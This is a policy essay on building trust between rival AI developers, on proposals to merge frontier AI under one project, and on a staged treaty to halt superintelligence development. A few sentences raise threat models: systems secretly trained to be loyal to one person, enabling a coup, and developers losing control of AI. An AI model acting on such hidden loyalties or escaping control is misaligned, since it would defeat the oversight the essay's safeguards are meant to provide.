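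### What a kept promise reveals

Where no government can enforce restraint, each side has to learn whether it can trust its rival. Suppose a government initially sees a 50 per cent chance that its rival is trustworthy, and the two agree to report serious AI incidents within a day. Trustworthy rivals keep this promise 95 per cent of the time, failing only by accident, while untrustworthy rivals keep it 50 per cent of the time.

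In a group of 200 rivals, half of them trustworthy, 95 of the trustworthy ones and 50 of the others would keep the promise, so a rival that keeps it has a 95 in 145 chance (0.655) of being trustworthy. A second kept promise raises that chance to 0.783, above the threshold of 2/3.

Now suppose reporting incidents requires so little sacrifice that untrustworthy rivals would do it 90 per cent of the time. A kept promise then reveals little, because nearly everyone keeps it. The first raises the probability that a rival is trustworthy only from 0.5 to 0.514, and it takes thirteen to pass 2/3. Even a trustworthy rival would have only about an even chance of keeping thirteen in a row. One slip would halve the odds that it is trustworthy, cancelling almost all the gain from thirteen kept promises.

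Even this is a little optimistic, because a trustworthy government may race out of fear. If there is a one in five chance of that, and untrustworthy governments always race, a 0.783 chance that the rival is trustworthy means only a 0.63 chance that it will hold back. It would then take a third kept promise to pass the threshold.

### Promises that are expensive to fake

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, by the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000), finds that trustworthy governments can reassure each other if they are willing to take bigger risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones are. They do this through costly signals, which are actions that a government planning to cheat would find too risky to imitate.

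In Kydd's model, two governments meet twice, and the second meeting usually matters more. If the stakes in the first meeting are tiny, a hostile government will cooperate to win trust and cheat later. If the stakes are too high, even an honest government won't take the risk. Between these extremes, an honest government cooperates and a hostile one cheats immediately, so each reveals what it is. Kydd argues that such a range exists however little the two governments trust each other at first, but that with less trust they have to start with smaller stakes.

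Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this in a laboratory with 321 people, almost all undergraduates. They paired players at random and gave each one either "benign" payoffs, which rewarded mutual cooperation most, or "hostile" payoffs, which rewarded exploiting a cooperative partner most. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign (one in three, one in two or two in three). They played a first round with lower, equal or higher stakes than the second, guessed their partner's type, and then played the second round for up to a dollar.

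Cooperation in the first round was stronger evidence that a player was benign when the stakes were higher. Benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes had been middling, as Kydd's model predicts.

But the players cooperated much less than the model predicts. In the best conditions, with high initial trust and suitable stakes, only 54 per cent of benign pairs both cooperated in the second round. With low initial trust, 60 to 80 per cent failed to do so even after moderate stakes. Many players were so pessimistic that they earned less than they could have. In one high-trust condition, the expected payoff in the first round was 91 cents for cooperating and 65 cents for defecting.

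The players were students playing for a dollar, and Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that officials deciding about national security may behave more rationally. Officials also have far more to lose, which might make them more cautious. Either way, the results suggest that a threshold calculated for perfectly rational players is probably too low for real ones.

In 1962, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a practical way to start, called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT). The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) explains that one side takes a conciliatory step without waiting for an agreement. The step should be small enough to reverse safely but large enough for the rival to notice a real change. If the rival responds with a comparable step, the first side takes a bigger one. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) lists Osgood's other rules,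 including announcing each step publicly, inviting a response, and continuing for a considerable time even if none comes.

On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered an end to the production of strategic bombers, and within ten days of the speech the two governments had agreed on a direct communications link. The treaty banning atmospheric tests followed in August. By autumn the exchange was stalling. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni blamed objections from allies, especially West Germany, and the approaching American election. He also thought the US government feared losing control, because the Soviets had begun to offer their own initiatives, which it would have to match.

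Kennedy was probably not following Osgood's plan. According to the Belfer Center article, Kennedy knew the book, but his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said that he himself had not heard of GRIT until much later and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. The success also followed eight years of work. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* (2009), the Soviet Union first proposed a separate test ban in 1955, and President Eisenhower tried and failed to conclude one. Kennedy's step came only months after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides.

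### Starting with few members

Trust is harder to achieve with more than two developers. Suppose restraint pays off only if everyone else also shows restraint, and the threshold is again 2/3. A developer with one rival needs to be 67 per cent confident that the rival will show restraint, while a developer with five independent rivals needs to be about 92 per cent confident in each.

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom study the standards that international organisations set for admission, and the order and speed with which they admit new members. They argue for sequential membership, in which the states most willing to cooperate begin and admit others later. The founders can then agree on demanding rules that later members must accept to join. If everyone joins at the outset, reluctant states can weaken the rules before they take effect.

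For AI, this would favour starting with a few frontier companies. Suppose three companies would accept monthly outside inspections and a fourth would accept only yearly ones. If all four have to agree, they will probably settle on yearly inspections. If the three begin alone, the fourth can join on their terms once it sees that inspections have not leaked its rivals' secrets, or once customers start to expect them. Amodei's plan, which begins with companies admitting embedded evaluators, follows a similar order.

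Sequential membership works less well if a powerful outsider, such as China, never joins. The founders would then have to decide how long they could restrain their own development while the outsider did not. The method is therefore better suited to safety standards, which are worth having even in a small group, than to limits on the pace of development.

### The problem of speed

Thirteen yearly rounds of promises are useless if AI capabilities change in months. Rendall and colleagues describe how AI that helps with AI research could speed up its own improvement, and say that early stages of this are arguably visible in the work of coding agents. They quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century's worth of technological progress is likely to happen in a decade unless the world agrees to slow down. At that pace, even the two informative promises in the first example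 might take too long.

The earlier evidence would also become less useful over time. A rival that kept its word when AI could write software may behave differently once it thinks AI could win a war, because the reward for cheating has grown. In Kydd's model, a hostile government deceives an honest one this way, by cooperating while the stakes are low.

Repeated dealings normally discourage cheating, since a cheater loses the benefits of later cooperation. Dasdan notes that the standard mathematical result requires players to be patient, expect to meet indefinitely, and see exactly what the others do. A developer that expected a decisive breakthrough might see the current round as the last one that mattered, so the threat of future retaliation would not deter it.

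This is a serious problem for *The Manhattan Trap*, in which Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence can give a decisive advantage only if capabilities jump very quickly. Such a jump makes a race more dangerous and mutual restraint more valuable, but it also leaves governments the least time to learn whether they can trust each other. They would have to reach an agreement before the jump, when many officials still doubt that it will happen.

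Rapid AI development rules out building trust through a long series of annual promises that commit each side to little, but it is not in itself a reason to merge rival programmes. Placing both under a joint authority would be an enormous first step, and in Kydd's model even honest governments refuse such steps when the stakes are too high. The Soviet government rejected one in 1946.

### Ways to build confidence faster

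Governments can improve verification, shorten each round or take steps that require greater sacrifice. The table shows how many kept promises it takes to pass the threshold, assuming throughout that trustworthy rivals have a 95 per cent chance of keeping each promise.

| How often an untrustworthy rival keeps the promise | Initial trust 1/2, threshold 2/3 | Initial trust 1/4, threshold 2/3 | Initial trust 1/4, threshold 1/3 |
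|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 80% | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| 90% | 13 | 34 | 8 |

Keeping a promise that an untrustworthy rival would keep only one time in five builds as much trust in one round as keeping thirteen low-stakes promises. A government might, for example, postpone a large training run and let the other side's inspectors confirm that the chips were idle. But trustworthy governments may also refuse to take such a step. If only 60 per cent of them would take it, a refusal would lower trust from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the refusing government might just be cautious.

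In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union did take large steps quickly. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw many of its shorter-range nuclear weapons. According to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992*, Bush told the Soviet government and close allies only hours beforehand and made most of the measures unconditional. Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev replied with similar cuts on 5 October. *Following START*, a study of why Bush acted, says that the United States took on significant risks and that the initiatives led to the largest reductions in the two arsenals to date. The National Security Archive (2016) calls the result "real disarmament at lightning speed", but notes that Bush was taking up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier.

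The conditions were unusually good, since the Cold War was over and the Soviet Union was less than three months from dissolving. But Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* describes the pledges as politically but not legally binding, with no means of verification. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, finds that unilateral steps are generally quicker and more flexible than treaties but typically lack joint monitoring. Even a step that requires a real sacrifice can go unanswered. When Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, the United States kept testing.

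Better verification instead reduces how much trust each side needs. A government with an initial trust of 1/2 and a threshold of 1/3 could hold back without waiting for any kept promises. If its initial trust were only 1/4, verification would still cut the number of easy promises it needs to see kept from 34 to 8. Better verification is probably the most valuable of the three improvements, because it helps even when the rival's intentions remain unclear.

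Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating often reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect superintelligence to be an easier case because training it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see and governments could keep separate from the computers that run military systems. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could supply further evidence.

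They concede that this could change if developers learn to spread training over many sites or to train with much less computing power. Rendall and his co-authors think better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A more immediate problem is that companies train commercial models in the same large data centres that a race would use, so a satellite image of a busy site reveals little about what its owner is building. Inspectors also have to be fast, because the payoff of 1.5 for restraining alone assumes that a government learns of cheating while it can still catch up. If a rival could gain a decisive lead in three months, annual inspections would leave that payoff close to 0.

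The simplest way to build trust faster is to shorten the rounds. Thirteen rounds take a little over a year if they are monthly, but only three months if they are weekly. Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged steps within days, and Gorbachev answered Bush in eight days. Companies that release models every few months could check one another's safety promises at each release. The American and Chinese governments could use their new incident channel for frequent small commitments, such as weekly reports.

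But the calculation assumes that an untrustworthy rival decides afresh each time whether to keep its promise. If it decides once to file every weekly report and cheat somewhere else, the thirteenth report adds almost no evidence beyond the first. Osgood wanted each side to vary its initiatives across fields, and that would help here too. A government that reports an incident one week, admits inspectors without notice the next, and then delays a training run gives its rival much better evidence than one that files the same report thirteen times.

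## Proposals to put frontier AI under one project

If rival AI programmes merged, their developers would not have to learn slowly, from kept promises, whether they can trust one another. But they would first need to settle who runs the project and what happens to developers who stay out, and the six main designs differ on both points. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a project under the US government alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield) includes a project that the United States would lead with its allies. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues) calls for a European laboratory, and *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls for a partnership of middle powers. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023)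 proposes a single project for the whole world. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) bases its design on Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites.

| Design | Who joins | Who decides | Developers outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | American companies, under government control | The US government, perhaps with a board that Congress creates | Could lose access to the chips they need |
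| US-led allied partnership | The United States, allied democracies and leading Western companies | The US government, after consulting the others | Get the newest chips later, or not at all |
| European "CERN for AI" | EU members, with like-minded countries perhaps joining later | Appointed leaders, under democratic oversight | Carry on as before |
| Middle-power partnership | Countries that cannot stay at the frontier alone | Appointed leaders, under the member states' oversight | Carry on as before |
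| MAGIC | Any country that signs the treaty | The member states together | May not train models above a set size |
| "Intelsat for AGI" | Nine founding countries, then other countries and companies that buy shares | Member countries, voting by investment | Need permission for the largest training runs, or their countries lose all AI-related trade |

### An American project, alone or with allies

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged the government to race for AGI with a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that the Defense Production Act might let a president do this without buying any companies, by requiring them to accept government contracts and reserving the chips that other developers need. Whether a president could go that far without Congress or the courts is disputed.

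A national project doesn't need foreign governments' consent, so it could probably start sooner than the others. It would still need the companies' staff and expertise. Belfield thinks nationalisation is very unlikely, because buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would provoke strong legal and political opposition. He expects the government to prefer a partnership in which the companies can still make a profit.

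His allied partnership is the last of four institutions, which he set out in 2024:

1. National regulators would require companies to give notice of frontier training runs, and later perhaps to obtain approval.
2. An International AI Agency would bring these national rules into line with one another and monitor compliance, as the IAEA does for nuclear material.
3. A Secure Chips Agreement would let countries import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules.
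4. The United States, its allies and leading Western companies would build frontier models together.

The steps before the partnership are binding rules that don't involve a merger, and they would be useful even if the partnership never formed. Access to chips would then attract developers to the partnership. Manufacturers would sell it their newest chips first, or sell them only to it. Once the partnership had trained a model on those chips and moved on to the next generation, it could pass the old ones to licensed companies.

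Belfield considers giving each member a vote, but expects the United States to refuse any arrangement in which the others could outvote or block it. Allies would have to rely on bargaining before joining and on the threat of leaving. They would have some leverage because companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply essential parts of the chip industry. But the East Asian allies depend on American military protection, so they could not easily threaten to start a rival project.

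The partners would share very large costs. A frontier training run cost between $10 million and $100 million in 2024, with the price of the chips spread over their working life. Belfield projected that by 2030 a run could use about 10,000 times as much computing power as OpenAI's GPT-4. The data centre would need hundreds of billions of dollars in investment and 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people.

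### Projects for countries that are behind

In 2024 the European Union's public supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of the year. Juijn and colleagues proposed a laboratory with 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips" so that the EU could catch up with the leading companies by 2026. They estimated that it would cost €30–35 billion over three years, including about €13 billion for the chips. Between three and ten research programmes would share the machines, each trying a different route to trustworthy AI. Reddel and Pataki add in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that participating countries and companies could receive dividends from the models the laboratory sold.

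EU governments would have to agree on where to spend the money. The proposal allows at most five campuses because training slows down when the chips are far apart. But every government would be tempted to ask for a campus, much as each Euratom member wanted a "fair return".

Abecassis and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, propose a wider group. They use the term "bridge powers" for countries with substantial AI talent and infrastructure but too little to stay at the frontier alone. In 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. They project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. Members would pool chips, researchers and data, and could share licences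 to the resulting models. Some countries could join as founders and others in smaller roles, such as research partners.

The case that the partnership is feasible rests partly on talent. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who have already left for American companies and may not want to come back. The partnership would also run on American chips, so the US government could hold it back by restricting exports.

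If it succeeded, either proposal would give the leading companies another competitor rather than merge them. Membership might still give these countries more influence over international rules, but it would not by itself reduce the pressure to race.

### One project for the whole world

Only MAGIC would be allowed to train the most advanced models. Countries that signed its treaty would make cloud companies block any training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and would check one another's enforcement. They would also stop selling advanced chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that didn't sign. The threshold was strict even in 2023, since Belfield estimates that GPT-4 had used about twenty times that much computation.

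The project's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make them provably safe. They would build more capable models only if this succeeded. The first products would probably be narrow systems for science and medicine, and all members would share the benefits. *Taking control* (2023) combines the same consortium with a global cap on computing power, so that its researchers could study dangerous systems without having to race anyone.

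Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would accept the moratorium, which is the hardest part. Like the Baruch Plan, MAGIC would require rivals to accept the final arrangement at the outset. If rivals could verify the moratorium, they would not need a joint laboratory to end the race, though it would let research continue under supervision and give members a reason to keep obeying. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* instead starts with the halt and treats a global project as one possible condition for ending it.

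The moratorium would also become harder to enforce as better algorithms reduced the computing power developers needed. MAGIC would have to keep lowering the threshold, and its members would have to monitor more and more computers.

### A merger on temporary terms

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States quickly brought its allies into a joint satellite project by postponing the hardest questions. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Under these agreements, the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and its share could not fall below 50.5 per cent, but important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent from other members. In return for these terms, it promised to renegotiate later. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969.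 The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent and took management away from the American company that had run the system.

In Forethought's version for AGI, the founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Forethought suggests that the other democracies form a coalition to bargain together before they approach the United States. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise undertake. Members would need its permission for any other run above 10²⁷ operations, and would have to show that the resulting model could not do much to automate AI research. Countries that stayed out but respected the limit would get a share of the profits, access to some models, and a promise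 that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five other founders. But the draft treaty in the proposal's appendix omits the founders' consent. Without it, the United States could end up making even major decisions alone, because companies can buy shares but cannot vote. If companies bought all of the 23 per cent available to later members, and the count excluded those shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent of the vote.

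The other founders would also have physical means of stopping the project. Half of its computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders from every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and unlocking the model would require two-thirds of the founders to agree.

As with Intelsat, the first terms would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. By then the American government might have less reason to share power than it had in 1973, when a global satellite network still needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them. AGI might let the leading member do without its partners, so the partners would be wise to settle the permanent terms before the project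 succeeded.

Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continue, while Belfield estimates $10–100 billion for 2030. These estimates differ by at least a factor of ten, so it is unclear whether countries would have to merge their programmes to afford frontier AI or would merely save money by merging.

### What a merger would gain

A merger would end the race among its members. It might also put them further ahead of outsiders by pooling their chips, which would give them time to pause when AI began to speed up AI research. Forethought thinks even a few months could be hugely valuable, and would accept reaching AGI sooner in exchange for more control over the pace.

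Forethought was less convinced in its 2024 note on a single Western project. It said that teams inside one project might still race each other, and that regulation could restrain companies that stay separate. Pooling chips might not lengthen the West's lead, since a larger bureaucracy could slow the work and the Chinese government might respond by merging its own developers.

Better security is another possible gain. According to Belfield, no company in 2024 had security likely to stop organised cybercriminals, let alone a hostile state. Keeping states out could require intrusive vetting, windowless offices and a ban on personal devices at work. Companies are unlikely to impose such conditions while their competitors offer staff more pleasant ones. A government could impose them on a merged project, and would have fewer separate systems to defend, but it could also impose them on several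 companies at once. Forethought concludes that a merger would probably make models harder to steal but give thieves more reason to try, so it is unclear whether fewer thefts would succeed.

### Concentrated power and lost alternatives

When several companies have similar AI, each can expose another's misconduct, and each has a reason to sell its best models before a competitor does. Forethought argues that a single project would weaken both checks. The project's leaders could keep the most advanced systems for themselves, and few outsiders would have the expertise to notice if someone had secretly trained those systems to be loyal to a particular person. The project would probably also work more closely with the president, whose attention would otherwise be divided among several companies. This could make a coup easier and, at the extreme, let a small group hold power permanently.

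A merger could also narrow the search for safe methods. Competing companies have a reason to publish safety research, because doing so makes them look more responsible than their rivals. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one secure facility. A merged project can employ several teams, as the European laboratory would, but a single leadership would decide which to fund. If it backed the wrong method, there might be no independent developer with a better one.

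Including allies should make abuse harder. Belfield ranks an allied project as more resistant to misuse than either a national project or private development, because a president would struggle to secretly persuade foreign governments and companies to support a dangerous plan. But the allies in his design would have no vote, and their threat to leave would matter less once the project had what it needed from them. Votes and kill switches like those in the Intelsat design would be a stronger check.

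Power could still become concentrated if companies stay separate, because one of them could pull far ahead once AI does most AI research. To prevent this, Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell its rivals models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. It also describes a partial merger, in which a central project would do only the initial training and safety tests, and private companies would adapt the models and sell them. Forethought says opposing a full merger could be a mistake if governments proved unable to regulate competing companies or protect them from theft, or if someone designed reliable checks on a single project.

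### Safeguards inside a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US government should centralise AGI development, but proposes seven safeguards in case it does:

- Technical staff report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability.
- Work stops if the risk crosses a set threshold, and moves to each new stage only after staff have made a positive case that it is safe.
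- A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, can reject key decisions such as training a new model.
- Internal auditors examine how managers handle risk, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe.
- A geopolitics division tracks rival countries and plans for crises such as the theft of a model, a military threat or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
- A research group develops ways to verify international limits on AI.
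- The board sets limits on how much research AI systems may do on their own.

Some details come from existing institutions. Urgent warnings could travel through a channel like CRITIC, an American intelligence system that in its first year cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who objected to a decision could stay anonymous by having a representative argue their case.

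These safeguards would mainly help well-meaning leaders learn of a danger and stop in time. They would do less to restrain leaders who wanted to abuse the project. The board is the most promising safeguard against abuse because Congress would grant its powers, but it would still depend on the project's staff to carry out its decisions. Forethought asks what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had become hugely powerful, and the seven safeguards do not resolve this. The project could also abandon a rule more easily than it could ignore a competitor. The Intelsat design comes closer to an answer by giving foreign governments the means to shut the project down, though half of the project's computing power would still be in the United States.

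### Why outsiders might attack

Even a project with excellent internal checks could frighten countries outside it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would sabotage any project that seemed close to giving one state complete dominance. As in *The Manhattan Trap*, rivals would have reason to fear both that the project would succeed and that its makers would lose control of the AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

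A rival could spy on an American Manhattan Project for AI, then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that did not work, the rival could openly target the data centres or their power plants, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, and the rival could sabotage it during construction. Satellites could easily spot the project, and many of the researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals.

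The argument applies to any bid for dominance, including one by a private company. A merger makes the problem worse mainly because it shows rivals that a government is behind the effort and gives them one obvious target. Belfield thinks an allied project would seem less threatening than a national one, since its members would have trouble planning a surprise attack together. It could also share its safety test results with rivals, edited to protect secrets. Forethought proposes giving outsiders a financial stake and a promise to respect their sovereignty, though the Chinese government would have to believe a promise from a group that might soon be too powerful to punish for breaking it. MAGIC would avoid the problem only if China and the United States both joined from the start.

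Sabotage is a more complicated deterrent than Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest. A missile strike on an American data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, so a rival might hesitate until it was too late. It might also misjudge how close the project was to success, and attack too early or not at all. They recognise part of this danger, and want governments to agree in advance on what each kind of attack would mean and to build data centres away from cities.

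They also think the threat of sabotage could help governments coordinate. A state that feared an attack would have a reason to admit inspectors, who could distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only ran consumer services. Inspections would give the governments some of the confidence they lacked, and the two sides might eventually build a joint off-switch while keeping their programmes separate.

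### Mergers that begin small

Belfield's partnership is the most fully staged of these proposals. It would begin with an agreement on a pilot project and an advance order for the next generation of chips. The partners would then train one frontier model and decide whether to build a larger cluster, repeating that decision every one or two years. They would bring in the remaining private and national projects only after this had gone well. Each step would let them learn about one another before they risked more money, much as CERN's members approved one particle accelerator at a time.

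The European laboratory would start with EU members and might admit like-minded countries later. Its founders could set the security rules before anyone else joined, the advantage that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom see in sequential membership. The Intelsat design also starts with a small group. It leaves out Taiwan, despite the island's importance in chipmaking, to make China more likely to join. MAGIC would increase the power of its models gradually, but its members would have to accept the moratorium immediately. A national project could skip the stages if the government took control of the chips.

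Governments could also merge less of the work. One proposal in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) would limit only the most dangerous abilities, especially AI research, and leave developers free to improve useful ones such as forecasting. This would demand less of the companies, but it depends on whether developers can separate these abilities in practice, which Forethought considers uncertain. Under another proposal, once AI crossed an agreed threshold, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and call other countries together to draft treaties. A month is very little time to do that. Even for satellites, a much less dangerous subject, negotiators took more than two years, from February 1969 to May 1971, to agree on Intelsat's permanent terms.

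Belfield doesn't expect China ever to join his partnership, because the risk of espionage would be too great. In the final phase of his plan, the partnership would negotiate with adversaries and might let them inspect its work. The staged merger would therefore still leave at least two separate programmes, and peace between them would depend on verification.

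## A draft treaty that proceeds in stages

Governments that keep their AI programmes separate could still agree to halt them and check one another's compliance. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to do this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Their treaty would stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China. Companies would keep their chips and could go on selling existing models. The plan begins with voluntary steps that governments could take now and ends in binding rules, without a merger.

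### From a declaration to a treaty

Scher and colleagues describe six stages, which they call "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". They set no tests for moving from one stage to the next, but readers can infer what each stage would have to achieve from what the following one requires.

The American and Chinese leaders begin with a joint declaration in which they rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, financial systems, hospitals or elections. Each government starts tracking the chips and AI research in its own country, declares a little of what it finds and funds early work on verification. Both also open talks with other interested governments. Before going further, each would need a fairly complete inventory of its large data centres so that it could disclose them.

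In the second stage, senior AI and cybersecurity officials set up secure lines of communication, much like the incident channel announced in September 2026. Once a year the two governments confidentially tell each other what their most consequential AI systems can do, what hardware runs them, and where their data centres are, but they keep the models and algorithms secret. They also give notice of major training runs, while other countries make voluntary commitments and begin making their own disclosures. Before negotiating limits, each government would need to check the other's disclosures against its own satellite images and intelligence, and the two would need at least a prototype system for monitoring chips.

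In the third stage, the two governments negotiate a ban on large training runs, along with rules for chips and research, and test whether inspectors can verify how chips are being used. The trials would have to show that inspectors can recognise banned training without learning military or commercial secrets. The treaty and its permanent institutions take effect in the fourth stage. In the fifth, researchers use the halt to work on making superintelligence safe, and in the sixth the world puts their solutions into practice.

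These steps are very uneven. Each government gives up little except information until the treaty takes effect. Then all the main limits begin at once, including a ban on training at a scale that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded by mid-2025. The draft has no intermediate limit, such as a freeze at the current scale of training, which would require a smaller sacrifice and give inspectors a real limit to check. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* distinguishes "stepping stones" that legislators could pass more easily from harder measures that address the core problem, and acknowledges that it has much more to offer on the harder measures.

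### What the treaty would limit

Scher and colleagues limit the number of computing operations because nobody can reliably predict an AI model's abilities before training it. They would prefer to limit the abilities directly.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved methods only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
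| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ | Banned |

The ban starts at the same level as in the MAGIC proposal, slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ operations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so it would be hard to break the ban with a smaller cluster. Governments would register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The treaty text gives them 120 days to register and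 consolidate everything, but the draft's timetable allows two years for the smallest clusters, which are the hardest to find.

Inspectors would stay at the declared sites, helped by cameras and measurements of power use. They could rerun a sample of an operator's declared work and compare the results. They could also allow only slow cables between chips. Training requires much faster connections than running a finished model does, so a company could still serve its customers but would struggle to train a new model. Operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not verify.

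Limiting chips would not be enough, because better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. The treaty therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It restricts work on better AI chips and on methods for spreading training across many small sites, but not specialised research such as drug discovery.

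The restrictions on research are the hardest part of the treaty to verify. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports that developers needed fewer than eight H100s to work out about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight is half the size of the smallest cluster the treaty would register. Researchers usually need larger experiments to find out whether an idea works at scale, and those are easier to detect. Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support the restrictions, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, auditors inside companies and AI tools that screen code, though some are not ready for use. Scher guesses informally that banning the research would cut it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. Even 1 per cent might matter if the halt lasted decades.

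An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the coalition by consensus. A technical body beneath it would track chips, run inspections and update the thresholds. In an emergency, its director could tighten a limit for thirty days without waiting for the Council. Any member could request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's approval.

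Since the Council acts by consensus, the American and Chinese governments could each block an inspection of their own territory or a finding that they had broken the treaty. Baruch tried to remove the veto over punishment in 1946, while this draft gives one to each of the two strongest powers. That makes the treaty easier for them to accept but harder to enforce against them. To compensate, the draft has both countries gather their own intelligence and promise not to obstruct each other's efforts. Each could also treat the other's refusal to allow an inspection as a warning.

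### States that stay outside

A country that did not join could continue the race, or let companies from member states move their research there. The coalition would respond by refusing to sell it AI chips or the machines that make them. This could work because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Countries that joined would get access to monitored chips, and poorer ones would get help with costs. MIRI expects countries that stay out to fall behind as their chips wear out. It also proposes banning imports of their AI services.

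If sanctions and diplomacy failed, the treaty would let members sabotage a project to build superintelligence, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Members would have to limit the harm to civilians, explain the attack publicly and stop once the danger had passed. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty would not be bound by this promise. Scher and colleagues argue that stating these terms openly would strengthen deterrence and discourage abuse.

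The rules might also seem unfair to countries that did join. The United States and China could amend the treaty by themselves, while other members could only make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. The treaty would initially favour these two countries, and Argentina and Brazil long refused to join the NPT because it favoured five nuclear powers.

A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its most advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence. It is hard to imagine the United States or China giving up this hardware before withdrawing. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, and mention stronger ones, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the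 other's clusters.

### When to lift the limits

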